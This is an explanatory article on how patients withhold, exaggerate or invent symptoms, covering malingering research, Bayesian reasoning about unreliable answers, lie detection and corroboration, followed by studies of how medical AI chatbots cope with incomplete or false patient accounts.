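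Merckelbach and Dandachi-FitzGerald, writing for the Society of Clinical Psychology, describe an experiment in which healthy volunteers filled in a symptom list and researchers then gave them false feedback about some of their answers. A third of the volunteers invented explanations for symptoms they had not originally reported.

### Why estimates of feigning vary so widely

*Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* puts malingering at about 5% in clinical samples and over 50% in some forensic samples, which consist of people assessed for legal purposes. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in malingering, because the two groups have different things to gain. The rest depends on which test the researchers used, how many failures they required to classify someone as malingering, and whom they tested.

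Roor and colleagues combined 47 studies of 6,484 patients in ordinary clinical care. They found that 16% failed a performance validity test, though the rate in individual groups ranged from 0% to 72%. In the four studies that excluded patients with a possible external incentive to do poorly, 10% failed. The choice of test made an even bigger difference. Of two widely used tests, 25% of patients failed the Word Memory Test and 9% failed the Test of Memory Malingering.

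Some of the patients who failed were probably trying their best, so the failure rate is not the share of patients who are faking. If a test wrongly fails 10% of honest patients, a clinic where everyone is honest will have a 10% failure rate, the same as in the studies that excluded outside gain. On the same figures, an overall failure rate of 16% would mean that only about 10% of patients were underperforming. This is a rough correction, because the true error rate differs between tests and must be below 10% for the Test of Memory Malingering.

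The rate of invalid performance also depends on how many failed tests researchers require. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation* reports rates of 15% to 49% among adults being assessed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in studies that required one failed test, and 9% to 19% in studies that required several.

The highest estimates come from independent medical evaluations, in which an insurer or employer pays an outside clinician to examine a claimant. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* (Darzi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of 9,794 claimants, most with head injuries or chronic pain. The share judged to be exaggerating their symptoms ranged from 17% to 67%.

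The 67% figure came from a study of only 42 people with memory complaints. It counted anyone who met at least one of six criteria, one of which was having a paid job. Another study in the review required people to meet all three of its conditions, including failing at least two tests. Darzi and colleagues note that the field has no single reliable standard for deciding who is exaggerating.

Clarke, Craig and colleagues (2025), in *The stigmatization of patients with chronic pain due to assessed exaggeration*, criticize the chronic pain part of the review by Darzi and colleagues. They report that all 11 pain studies came from one group of researchers, who used their own criteria for malingering. Nearly all the patients came from the archives of one psychology practice in the southeastern United States. Two of the papers describe drawing patients from 772 referrals to the practice between 1998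 and 2003, which suggests that the review counted some people more than once. Darzi and colleagues state that none of their studies overlapped. Clarke and colleagues are pain specialists arguing for their patients, but the matching descriptions are a strong reason to doubt the review's patient count.

*Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain* reports that about a third of respondents from the general public admitted that they had feigned symptoms at some time. In a Dutch survey of the public, 34% did. Like the withholding figures, these cover a lifetime, and they include people who feigned only once, such as by inventing a headache to get a day off work.

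### Bayes' rule when some answers are false

None of these studies gives the probability that a particular answer is false, but Bayes' rule shows how much a given error rate would matter. In the earlier example, a finding present in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it had a likelihood ratio of 9 and raised a 10% probability of disease to 50%. Now suppose the finding is a symptom the doctor asks about, and one patient in five (an illustrative figure) says yes whether or not they have it. Suppose also that such patients are equally common among people with and without the disease.

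Among 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. Of these, 20 say yes regardless, and 72 of the other 80 have the symptom and say so, which makes 92. Of the 900 without the disease, 180 say yes regardless and 72 of the other 720 have the symptom, which makes 252. So 344 patients say yes and 92 of them have the disease, about 27%. In general, if *f* is the share who always say yes, and the symptom occurs in a share *s* of the sick and *w* of the well:

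likelihood ratio of a yes = (*f* + (1 − *f*)*s*) ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)*w*)

Here the ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.3. It cannot exceed 1 ÷ *f*. If one patient in five is unreliable, the limit is 5, even for a symptom that never occurs in healthy people.

In this example, a "no" is as informative as it would be if every patient were truthful, because only truthful patients say it. Withholding makes a "no" less informative. If one patient in five answers "no" regardless of the truth, a "yes" still has a likelihood ratio of 9, but a "no" lowers a 10% probability to about 3.3% instead of 1.2%. Doctors therefore have most reason to check a "yes" when the patient could gain from appearing ill, and a "no" when the question is embarrassing.

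Asking the same patient about more symptoms doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the doctor asks about a second symptom with the same frequencies, independent of the first among the sick and among the well. If the unreliable patients say yes to both questions, a second yes raises the probability only from 27% to 31%. If the doctor instead finds a physical sign that is just as informative and doesn't depend on the patient's word, the probability rises to 77%.

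### Judging honesty from demeanour

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined research in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without training or equipment. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies but also mistook 39% of the truths for lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (47/39). If one patient in ten is lying, a typical observer's judgement that a particular patient is lying raises the probability from 10% to 12%.

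Lie-detection studies usually use equal numbers of lies and truths, a design that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines, but few clinics see that mixture. If 90% of patients tell the truth, a doctor who believes everyone would be right 90% of the time, while one who judges demeanour as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's observers did would be right about 60% of the time.

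Experienced or confident people don't seem to be better at detecting lies. In a later analysis by the same researchers, reported in Science News' *Lie defectives*, experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. In *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) found a correlation of 0.04 between how sure people were and how often they were right, which is indistinguishable from zero. People also strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence, according to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011). A patient who hesitates or loses track of what they were saying because of illness could easily give that impression.

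These experiments mostly didn't involve doctors and patients, and a doctor has more information than a stranger's manner. Merckelbach and Dandachi-FitzGerald came closer to testing clinical judgement when they compared neuropsychologists' impressions of 203 patients with the results of validity tests. The clinicians doubted 16 of the 30 patients who failed and 35 of the 173 who passed. That gives their doubts a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, which is better than demeanour alone but well short of a good test. The validity tests make mistakes too, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

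Clinicians disagree about which signs suggest that a patient is exaggerating. In *Plausibility Judgments of Atypical Symptoms Across Cultures*, 57% of the professionals surveyed thought there were no clear signs. Those who described clues most often mentioned inconsistency within the patient's account, or between the account and the patient's behaviour or past. That clue at least points to facts that someone can check. Some official guidance is no more reliable than intuition. The *DSM*, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, lists antisocial personality disorder and failure to cooperate with treatment as grounds for suspecting malingering. *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* found that neither was related to over-reporting, though its two studies had only 70 participants in total.

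### Getting a better answer

The way a doctor asks questions can prevent some errors in a patient's history. Doctors usually begin with an open question, such as "What happened?", and let the patient describe the problem in their own words. They then ask specific questions to cover what the patient forgot or thought irrelevant. The order matters because specific questions can suggest answers. A patient who has just heard a list of heart attack symptoms may recognise a few that they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned.

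For sensitive subjects, doctors often word the question so that the embarrassing answer sounds ordinary. "Many people miss some of their tablets. How often does that happen to you?" is easier to answer honestly than "Do you take your tablets?" This wording addresses the fear of judgement, which Levy and colleagues found to be the most common reason patients withhold information. Seeing patients alone can also make it easier for them to answer honestly, especially when the person who brought them may have hurt them. With an independent interpreter, patients who speak another language don't have to answer through the person who came with them.

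Appealing to honesty has less support. In *Moral Reminders Do Not Reduce Symptom Over-Reporting Tendencies*, Niesten, Müller and colleagues (2017) gave 24 people seeking treatment for ADHD a questionnaire designed to make them think about morality, and compared them with 27 who didn't get it. The reminded group over-reported slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

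Many doctors ask an important question again later in the conversation, in different words. A patient who first said the pain started on Monday may now remember that it woke them on Sunday night. Asking patients to explain instructions in their own words catches misunderstandings they were too embarrassed to admit. Repeating questions works less well against deliberate deception, because a patient can prepare a false story and tell it the same way each time, and an honest patient's account may change as their memory changes.

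### Checking the history against other evidence

Corroboration means checking a patient's account against examination, tests, records or other people. Each source has its own weaknesses.

| Source | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and witnesses | What happened during a blackout that the patient can't remember | They also forget, and may have their own reasons to shade the story |
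| Pharmacy records | Medicines the patient didn't mention, or repeat prescriptions nobody collected | Collecting a drug doesn't prove that the patient took it |
| Hospital records | Earlier operations, scans and diagnoses | Staff may have copied an old mistake |
| Physical examination | Strength in a leg that the patient can't move on request | Some patients have weakness that they don't control, even though the nerves and muscles work |
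| Drug levels in blood or urine | No trace of the epilepsy drug that the patient reports taking daily | Vomiting, poor absorption and the timing of the sample all affect the result |

A pharmacy record under the patient's name can't show a tablet borrowed from a friend, and 14% of Levy's younger group and 9% of the older group had concealed taking someone else's medication. A urine test might detect the drug if the laboratory tests for it. Hospital records can also contain errors, as two patients' charts did in the AMIE study.

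A source adds evidence only if it is independent of the patient's account. If a chart contains "no regular medicines" because the patient told a nurse so last year, it doesn't confirm the same answer today, and treating it as separate evidence would count the patient's account twice.

Blood tests can sometimes show that a history is wrong with almost no other evidence, as they can for the two people who injected insulin. When the pancreas makes insulin, it releases an equal amount of a fragment called C-peptide, which manufactured insulin doesn't contain. Low blood sugar with high insulin and very little C-peptide therefore points to an injection. Some diabetes tablets make the pancreas release both, so the laboratory also has to test for those drugs. The results don't show who injected the insulin or why, so doctors need other evidence to distinguish malingering, factitious disorder, an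 accident and an attempt to harm the patient.

### When clinicians disbelieve patients who are ill

A doctor who ignores a doubtful report makes a larger error than one who gives it less weight. In the worked example, where one patient in five was unreliable, a yes still raised the probability of disease from 10% to 27%. A doctor who dismissed the answer would leave the estimate at 10% and might not order the test that would find the disease. Doctors can also doubt patients who show no sign of distorted reporting, as neuropsychologists did with 35 patients who then passed validity tests. In *Experts' failure to consider the negative predictive power of symptom validity tests*, Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues argue that a normal result should reduce suspicion, and that experts overlook this.

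The tests can be unfair to some groups. Roor and colleagues set aside two groups in whom failures were probably false alarms: severely ill patients with schizophrenia and related disorders, and older Portuguese patients with mild memory problems, most of whom had less than six years of schooling. About 70% of the 85 people in these groups failed, so a clinician who relied on the standard pass mark would have suspected most of them.

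People with chronic pain are vulnerable for another reason, because no test can measure how much pain they feel. Clarke and colleagues describe assessors who expect a visible injury to explain the pain and suspect exaggeration when they can't find one. Some assessors measure grip strength or give memory tests and treat a poor result as evidence that the pain is false. But chronic pain, poor sleep and medication can impair thinking, and grip tests can't reliably distinguish full effort from partial effort. Clarke and colleagues think that poorer patients and those from minority groups are more likely to suffer in disputed assessments, but their article is a commentary and doesn't measure how often any group is wrongly disbelieved.

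Women could face extra suspicion because of a mistake in how Darzi and colleagues presented their results. They conclude that exaggeration may occur in almost half of women and a third of men, but they compared studies in which at least 40% of participants were women, where the rate was 47%, with studies that had fewer women, where it was 31%. Both rates are for men and women combined, so they don't show how many of the women exaggerated, or whether women did so more often than men in the same study. Darzi and colleagues also rate the evidence for the difference as low in certainty.

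When clinicians wrongly disbelieve patients, those patients may lose treatment or disability payments and may also become harder to assess. Clarke and colleagues describe patients who emphasise their suffering because earlier clinicians doubted it. The next clinician may then take the exaggeration as proof that nothing is wrong, even though the illness is real. Missing over-reporting can also cause harm. *Symptom overreporting and its consequences for treatment* (2025) links over-reporting to patients dropping out of treatment and to possible misdiagnosis, and recommends discussing validity test results with patients and the people who support them.

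A patient can also exaggerate symptoms and have a real disease. A man who has invented pain to obtain opioids can still develop an aortic tear, and his past lies don't change what a scan would show. If he arrives with sudden chest pain, the doctor can doubt his account and still examine him, record an ECG and order a scan if the findings justify it.

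## What happens when patients leave things out or describe them badly to an AI?

Chatbots do much worse when ordinary people describe a case to them than when given the full case as doctors wrote it. This is partly because people leave things out, and programs that ask more questions can partly make up for that. But in a large UK trial, people often failed to give the right diagnosis even after the chatbot had named it.

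### A trial with 1,298 people

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK each read a scenario, imagined it was happening to them at home, and said what the condition might be and where they would seek help.

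The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source. Most of the control group used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. The control group's results in the table come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

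| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than people without one, and no better at deciding where to seek care. Even with the full scenario, the models recommended the right action only 56% of the time, so perfect communication would still have left many people with bad advice.

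Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that the figures for the models alone are somewhat misleading, because people experienced with LLMs probably wrote the queries for those tests. Doctors had also chosen the facts in each scenario. Her objection doesn't affect the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, since both groups were members of the public working from the same scenarios.

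The participants were not ill, so they could answer follow-up questions only from the scenario or by inventing something. A real patient can press on the sore spot or try to remember when the pain began. But the participants had also just read a clear description of their symptoms, which real patients have to put together for themselves.

### Where the right answer got lost

The chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations, heise online reports. That was about 22 to 30 percentage points less often than when they were given the full scenario. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 30 points.

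The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes in a study of chatbot health advice appeared to be the user's, because people typed too little or left out the most relevant symptoms. One participant, given a scenario that described gallstones, told the chatbot about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion.

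The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found incomplete or incorrect information from participants and misleading or incorrect information from the models, according to Nature Asia (2026). A GP who co-wrote the study says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbots sometimes misinterpreted key details.

The second loss happens after the chatbot replies and has little to do with the history. The GP explains that participants didn't always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they gave their final answer. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* adds that replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart. A person given four possible diagnoses, one of them right, usually lacks the knowledge to choose between them. Better questions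 from the chatbot would help only if the answers let it shorten the list.

### Two descriptions of the same headache

Two participants were given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke that causes bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and suggested rest in a dark, quiet room. Science News points out that this advice could kill a patient with a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

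Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory that conducted the study, says nobody knows why such small changes in wording affected the reply so much. But the change did remove useful information, because a headache that reaches full strength almost at once is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, and "terrible" describes only how bad the pain is.

The second participant left out an important fact, but the model also didn't prompt the participant for it. A doctor who heard about a terrible headache and a stiff neck would want to know how quickly the pain came on. Even if it had built up slowly, the doctor would worry about meningitis, an infection around the brain that causes the same three symptoms. One question could have prevented the mistake, so this case shouldn't be counted only as user error.

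### Would newer models do better?

The strongest objection to the study is that its models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions or make better use of a vague description. The GP writing for Gavi responds that studies of newer systems in patient triage suggest the same problems remain.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers ran 60 written cases under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The system recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. Clinicians had written the cases, so the system can misjudge urgency even from a good description. The study didn't test how much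 a poor description would add to the problem.

The direct test would be to repeat the Oxford experiment with members of the public and 2026 models, but nobody seems to have published such a study yet. A registered trial listed by Syfrah randomly assigns laypeople to diagnose common illnesses using either the Chinese LLM DeepSeek or a search engine.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) had resident doctors and LLMs question the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The residents diagnosed 48% of cases correctly, taking about seven turns per case, and the LLMs diagnosed 27% correctly, taking about twelve. The LLMs did worse despite longer interviews, so they either asked less useful questions or made worse use of the answers.

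*MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric consultations, found a similar gap between 12 LLMs and human clinicians. On five objective measures of clinical competence, medical trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the strongest LLM built for medicine, and experts scored 37 points higher. The experts also got better ratings for interviewing (4.25, against 3.72 for the best LLMs), but the best LLMs scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour and for expressing empathy.

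Tests with simulated patients or exam questions may not reliably show how a model will perform with real people. Bean and colleagues tried to use simulated users to predict when a model would fail with real people, but could not. According to heise online, models' scores on multiple-choice questions were higher than the scores of people using the models in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions while their users scored below 20%.

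### Asking for what is missing

Medical students learn checklists for describing a symptom, such as OLDCARTS: onset, location, duration, character, aggravating and relieving factors, radiation (whether the pain spreads), timing and severity. Asking about onset would have distinguished the two headaches. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance that history-taking has to close, and checks, among other things, whether a model asks the key questions first.

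The simplest remedy is to instruct the chatbot to interview the patient. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 US Fitbit users who had real symptoms, randomly assigning each to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the standard history questions, and two chose their own questions.

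The researchers measured accuracy in participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and counted the chatbot as correct if its list of five diagnoses included that one. The versions that asked standard questions were correct in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All four versions that asked questions did significantly better than the user-led version, and their accuracy was 27.6% higher on average.

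The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors couldn't ask questions, so the test didn't compare their interviewing with the chatbot's. Participants reported their own diagnoses, and some had lived with their illness for years and may have described it in a doctor's terms. Only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis. Google's researchers were testing their own company's system, and they scored the chatbot's list without testing whether users came away with the right answer. More than half of the loss in the Oxford experiment happened at that later step.

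*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design, which stops the model from diagnosing until it has covered the whole OLDCARTS checklist. Each question carries a tag for the feature it covers, and the software ticks off the tags. If the model tries to diagnose too soon, the software sends it back to questioning with a list of the missing features. The researchers tested the design on 150 cases adapted from medical exam questions, with an LLM playing the patient.

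| Version | Features asked about, of eight | Sets of diagnoses generated | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 2.4 | 1 | 38.0% |
| Checklist | 6.4 | 1 | 32.7% |
| Checklist | 6.7 | 5 | 49.3% |

Without the checklist, the model asked about fewer than three features before diagnosing, which is premature closure. The checklist fixed this except in interviews that reached the 15-turn limit, but it didn't improve accuracy by itself. With the checklist and one set of diagnoses, the system got 49 cases right, compared with 57 without the checklist, a difference small enough to be chance. Accuracy rose only when the system generated five sets and was counted correct if any of them contained the right disease, which gave it more guesses. A fair test would also have allowed five sets without the checklist.

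The software also marks a feature as covered when the model asks about it, before the patient has replied. If a patient with a headache is asked about onset and answers "I'm not sure, it just hurts", the software still counts onset as covered. A doctor would try again, perhaps by asking what the patient was doing when the pain started.

### Choosing questions for a vague patient

Asking every question on a list is slow, and many of the answers won't help distinguish between the likely diseases. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) gave their system a map that links 338 diseases to their symptoms, causes and risk factors. After each reply, one part of the system picks the two most likely diseases. It then follows the links to find other diseases that share their features, and the features that set them apart. A second part uses this section of the map to ask another question or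 give a diagnosis.

An LLM played the test patients from real emergency records, with instructions to be vague about the location, character, duration and onset of their symptoms and what made them better or worse. One might say only "my belly feels weird". Three doctors compared 41 pairs of replies without knowing which simulator had written each one. They preferred the vaguer simulator's reply in 46% of cases and the original simulator's in 24%.

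Across 275 patients, GPT-4.1-mini ranked the right disease first about 14% of the time on its own and 24% with the map and the list of likely diseases. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task reached 25% in 6.9 turns, compared with 14.1 turns for GPT-4.1-mini with the map. An older method, which stops once its confidence passes a fixed threshold, stopped after two turns and reached 11%. Longer interviews weren't always more accurate, since Gemini 2.0 Flash took 37 turns with the same map and reached 19%.

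Even the best version scored low. Some of the diseases were hard to identify by conversation alone, which would limit a doctor too. Four doctors who played patients found the system's questions realistic but noted that it sometimes neglected warning signs and past illnesses.

Systems can also repeat the history back to the patient, as AMIE did in the Boston clinic. A summary such as "you've had a bad headache since this morning" gives the patient a chance to add that it came on suddenly. This works only if the patient reads the summary carefully and realises that the missing detail matters.

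### Training a model to interview

Psychiatry depends on the interview more than most of medicine, because examinations and blood tests can rarely fill gaps in a patient's account. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on simulated first appointments using reinforcement learning, in which software scores each practice interview and adjusts the model towards behaviour that scores higher.

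They then compared the trained model with the original in 60 pairs of text consultations. In each pair, psychiatrists played the same patient for both models and disclosed certain facts only if the model established rapport and asked about them. Other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them.

The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. The psychiatrists rated its differential diagnosis as appropriate in 68% of consultations, compared with 33% for the original model, and its largest gains were in history-taking. Its consultations had a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original. The psychiatrists had agreed to finish the interview, but a distressed patient at home might give up well before the end.

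Even after training, the model missed at least one critical question in 60.6% of 127 simulated appointments, down from 96.9% before training. This measure is strict, because a single omission counts as a failure. If a case had ten critical topics and the model covered each one 91% of the time, independently of the others, it would still miss something in about 61% of interviews. The model usually missed questions because it ended the conversation too early. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a safety filter can't catch these omissions. It can only block what the model writes, such as a dangerous prescription.

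The study also measured how much simulated patients inflate a system's scores. On the same 60 cases, scored by the same software, the trained model's lead over the original was 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 1 with simulated patients and 0.21 with psychiatrists playing the patients. The trained model's interviews were also much shorter with simulated patients, at 16 turns. How much training helped on a given case with simulated patients correlated only weakly (0.14) with how much it helped with psychiatrists. Training improved scores in both settings, but the smaller gain with psychiatrists is a reason to discount the scores of systems tested only with simulated patients.

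No psychiatrist conducted the same interviews, so the experiment shows how much the training helped but not how the model compares with a clinician.

### Do people tell a machine more, or less?

Even an AI that asks good questions depends on patients answering it as fully as they would answer a doctor. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. The researchers told some that an AI chatbot would read the report and others that a doctor would. Reports for the chatbot averaged 229 characters, about a tenth shorter than those for the doctor, which averaged 256.

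A shorter report can still contain everything that matters, so Reis and his colleagues also scored how useful each one would be for judging urgency, using LLM-based measures that physicians had validated. The reports for the chatbot scored lower, including among participants who had the symptoms at the time. Wilfried Kunde, who led the study with Reis, suggests that many people expect a machine to match them to a standard pattern and to overlook what is particular about their case.

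Participants wrote one report and received no follow-up questions, so a chatbot that interviews people might get the details they left out. The researchers recommend that developers show users an example of a good description and program the AI to ask for missing details.

The result might be the opposite for subjects that people are more ashamed of, such as heavy drinking or missed tablets. Fear of judgement was the most common reason for withholding in the surveys by Levy and colleagues, so someone who believes that a program can't disapprove of them may be more willing to tell it the truth. But people who had hidden abuse, depression or suicidal thoughts often did so partly to keep them out of their medical record. A typed conversation with an AI is a written record from the first message, so these patients might tell it even less than they tell a doctor. The Würzburg experiment can't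 show whether either is true, because its two complaints, headache and flu, gave people little to hide.

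## What happens when a patient tells an AI something false?

Invented symptoms mislead AI systems more than hidden ones do. In an experiment with five LLMs, diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 22 percentage points when a simulated patient invented information, and by 10 points when the patient withheld it. A patient who is convinced of the wrong diagnosis can also lead an LLM to it, even when every fact they give is true. How easily this happens varies greatly between models. None of the researchers gave doctors the same tests, so nobody knows whether doctors would do better.

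### A patient who follows a script

Luo and colleagues built their test, MedDialBench, from 107 cases written for the exams in which medical students interview actors. They kept the 85 cases that at least one of their five LLMs could diagnose by questioning a cooperative patient. The other 22 depended on a physical examination or a scan.

A sixth LLM, Claude Opus 4.5, played every patient. Its instructions listed 8 to 16 facts that the patient knew, such as when the symptoms began. They also included a script for the patient's behavior, which an LLM had written for each case and the researchers had checked for plausibility. The patient gave only the main complaint at first and became difficult gradually.

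Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 played the doctor. Each could question the patient for up to 20 turns and then had to name a specific diagnosis. Another LLM judged whether the diagnosis matched the correct one, and a second LLM judge closely agreed with it on a sample of 220 conversations. The researchers also measured how many of the listed facts came out during the interview.

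Each of the 85 cases had 17 versions of the patient. One was cooperative, ten had a single difficult behaviour (five kinds, each at two strengths) and six combined two behaviours. Testing five models on every version produced 7,225 conversations. In a check of 70 conversations with difficult patients, the simulated patient fully followed its script in 94%.

### Invented facts and withheld facts

The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models, with each single behaviour at its stronger setting.

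| Patient's behaviour | Correct diagnoses | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% | |
| Incoherent | 81.2% | +2.4 |
| Domineering | 70.6% | −8.2 |
| Withholding | 68.9% | −9.9 |
| Denying findings | 68.5% | −10.3 |
| Fabricating | 56.5% | −22.4 |
| Withholding and domineering | 67.3% | −11.5 |
| Fabricating and withholding | 40.2% | −38.6 |
| Fabricating and denying findings | 37.4% | −41.4 |

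Fabrication was the only behaviour that, on its own, significantly lowered the accuracy of all five models. GPT-5.4 lost the least, at 18.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most, at 30.6 points, even though it had been the most accurate model with cooperative patients.

Incoherence did no harm because incoherent patients talked a lot and revealed slightly more of the facts than cooperative patients did. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, people often told the chatbot too little. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test patients who were both incoherent and brief.

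Patients who fabricated information still revealed most of the true facts. The share of listed facts they revealed fell by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 8 for patients who withheld information, yet accuracy fell more than twice as far. The models usually had the true facts in the conversation but still reached the wrong diagnosis.

Luo and colleagues conclude that thorough questioning can recover withheld facts but cannot make up for invented ones. The claim about withheld facts has reasonable support. When the patient was both withholding and domineering, the share of available facts gathered fell by 12 to 14 points for the two models that asked the most questions, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, and by 16 to 18 points for the two that asked the fewest, Claude and Gemini.

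The evidence that longer interviews don't help against invented symptoms is weaker. The researchers used an LLM to judge whether false information had caused each wrong diagnosis, and it found similar rates in long and short interviews. But a second judge agreed with it only moderately. Fabrication also lowered accuracy by 19 and 20 points for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, which held longer interviews, compared with 22 and 31 points for Claude and Gemini, so longer interviews may have helped a little. Because these models differ in many other ways, a better test would vary the number of questions the same model can ask.

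The gap between 22 points and 10 also depends on how the researchers designed the behaviours. In one case, the withholding patient revealed a hidden fact once the doctor had asked about it directly, explained why it mattered and offered reassurance. A patient who never revealed it would presumably have harmed performance more.

### Two difficult behaviours at once

To find out whether two behaviours make each other worse, Luo and colleagues calculate an observed-to-expected ratio:

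ratio = (accuracy with both behaviours × accuracy with neither) ÷ (accuracy with the first alone × accuracy with the second alone)

Withholding information alone lowered average accuracy from 78.8% to 68.9%, about 87% of its original level. Fabricating information alone lowered it to 56.5%, about 72% of its original level. If the two effects were independent, a patient who did both would lower accuracy to about 63% of its original level (87% of 72%), or 49.4%. The observed accuracy was 40.2%, which is 0.81 times the expected accuracy.

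A ratio below 1 means the combination did more damage than the separate effects predict. The other two pairs that included fabrication had ratios of 0.78 (with denial) and 0.70 (with incoherence). Incoherence did no harm by itself, but adding it to fabrication lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 40.9%. The three pairs without fabrication had ratios between 0.97 and 1.09, so their effects were roughly independent.

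Denial only removes information. Luo and colleagues think fabrication is different because it fills the gaps left by missing facts with a coherent false story.

### Vertigo diagnosed as a warning of stroke

In one of their cases, for example, a 59-year-old man changes position in bed and feels the room spinning (vertigo) for about three minutes, then recovers completely. He has benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, an inner-ear disorder in which certain head movements set off short attacks.

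All five models diagnosed this when he cooperated, when he only withheld facts and when he only fabricated them. When he did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke.

The withholding script hid nine of the patient's 15 facts at first, including how short the attack was and what had triggered it. The paper gives two versions of the false part of his story. In the main text, he reports slurred speech and blurred vision. In the appendix, he says at first that the attack lasted 10 to 15 minutes and that he still feels slightly unwell. Either version makes a TIA more plausible, and the evidence against one was missing.

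Only Qwen asked whether the attack had started just after he moved his head, such as by rolling over in bed, and his answer revealed the trigger. According to the paper, the vertigo returned when Qwen then performed a Dix-Hallpike test, in which a doctor tips the patient's head back to try to provoke it. MedDialBench includes no physical examination, so the simulated patient presumably made up the result.

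Suspecting a TIA was also sensible. A doctor who hears a 59-year-old describe slurred speech should investigate a possible stroke, because missing one is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. MedDialBench required a single diagnosis and gave no partial credit, so a cautious response to a false story counted as an error.

### A drug reaction that looked like meningitis

In another case, the simulated patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, stiff muscles and confusion. The patient denied some findings and invented others, including a pounding headache and a neck that hurt when looking down. Together with the real fever, the invented symptoms suggested meningitis, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis.

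Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medicines. The patient mentioned haloperidol, an antipsychotic, and Claude made the correct diagnosis. Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked.

Claude's protection here came from asking about something the patient hadn't lied about, not from asking more questions. With cooperative patients, its interviews were the shortest of the five, at about nine turns, while GPT-5.4's averaged more than 17. A doctor who always takes a medication history, whatever diagnosis they suspect, has the same protection.

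It works only if the patient is honest about medicines, and some of the people Levy and colleagues surveyed had not been. If this patient had hidden the haloperidol too, the interview might have contained nothing to contradict a diagnosis of meningitis.

### How a clinic differs from the experiment

MedDialBench measures how diagnosis can go wrong when a model has only the conversation. Hospital staff could also feel the second patient's rigid muscles, look at the prescription chart and test the fluid around the brain and spine for infection. Accuracy would probably fall less for a system that received such findings. A chatbot talking to someone at home usually doesn't have them, so the experiment is closer to that situation than to hospital care.

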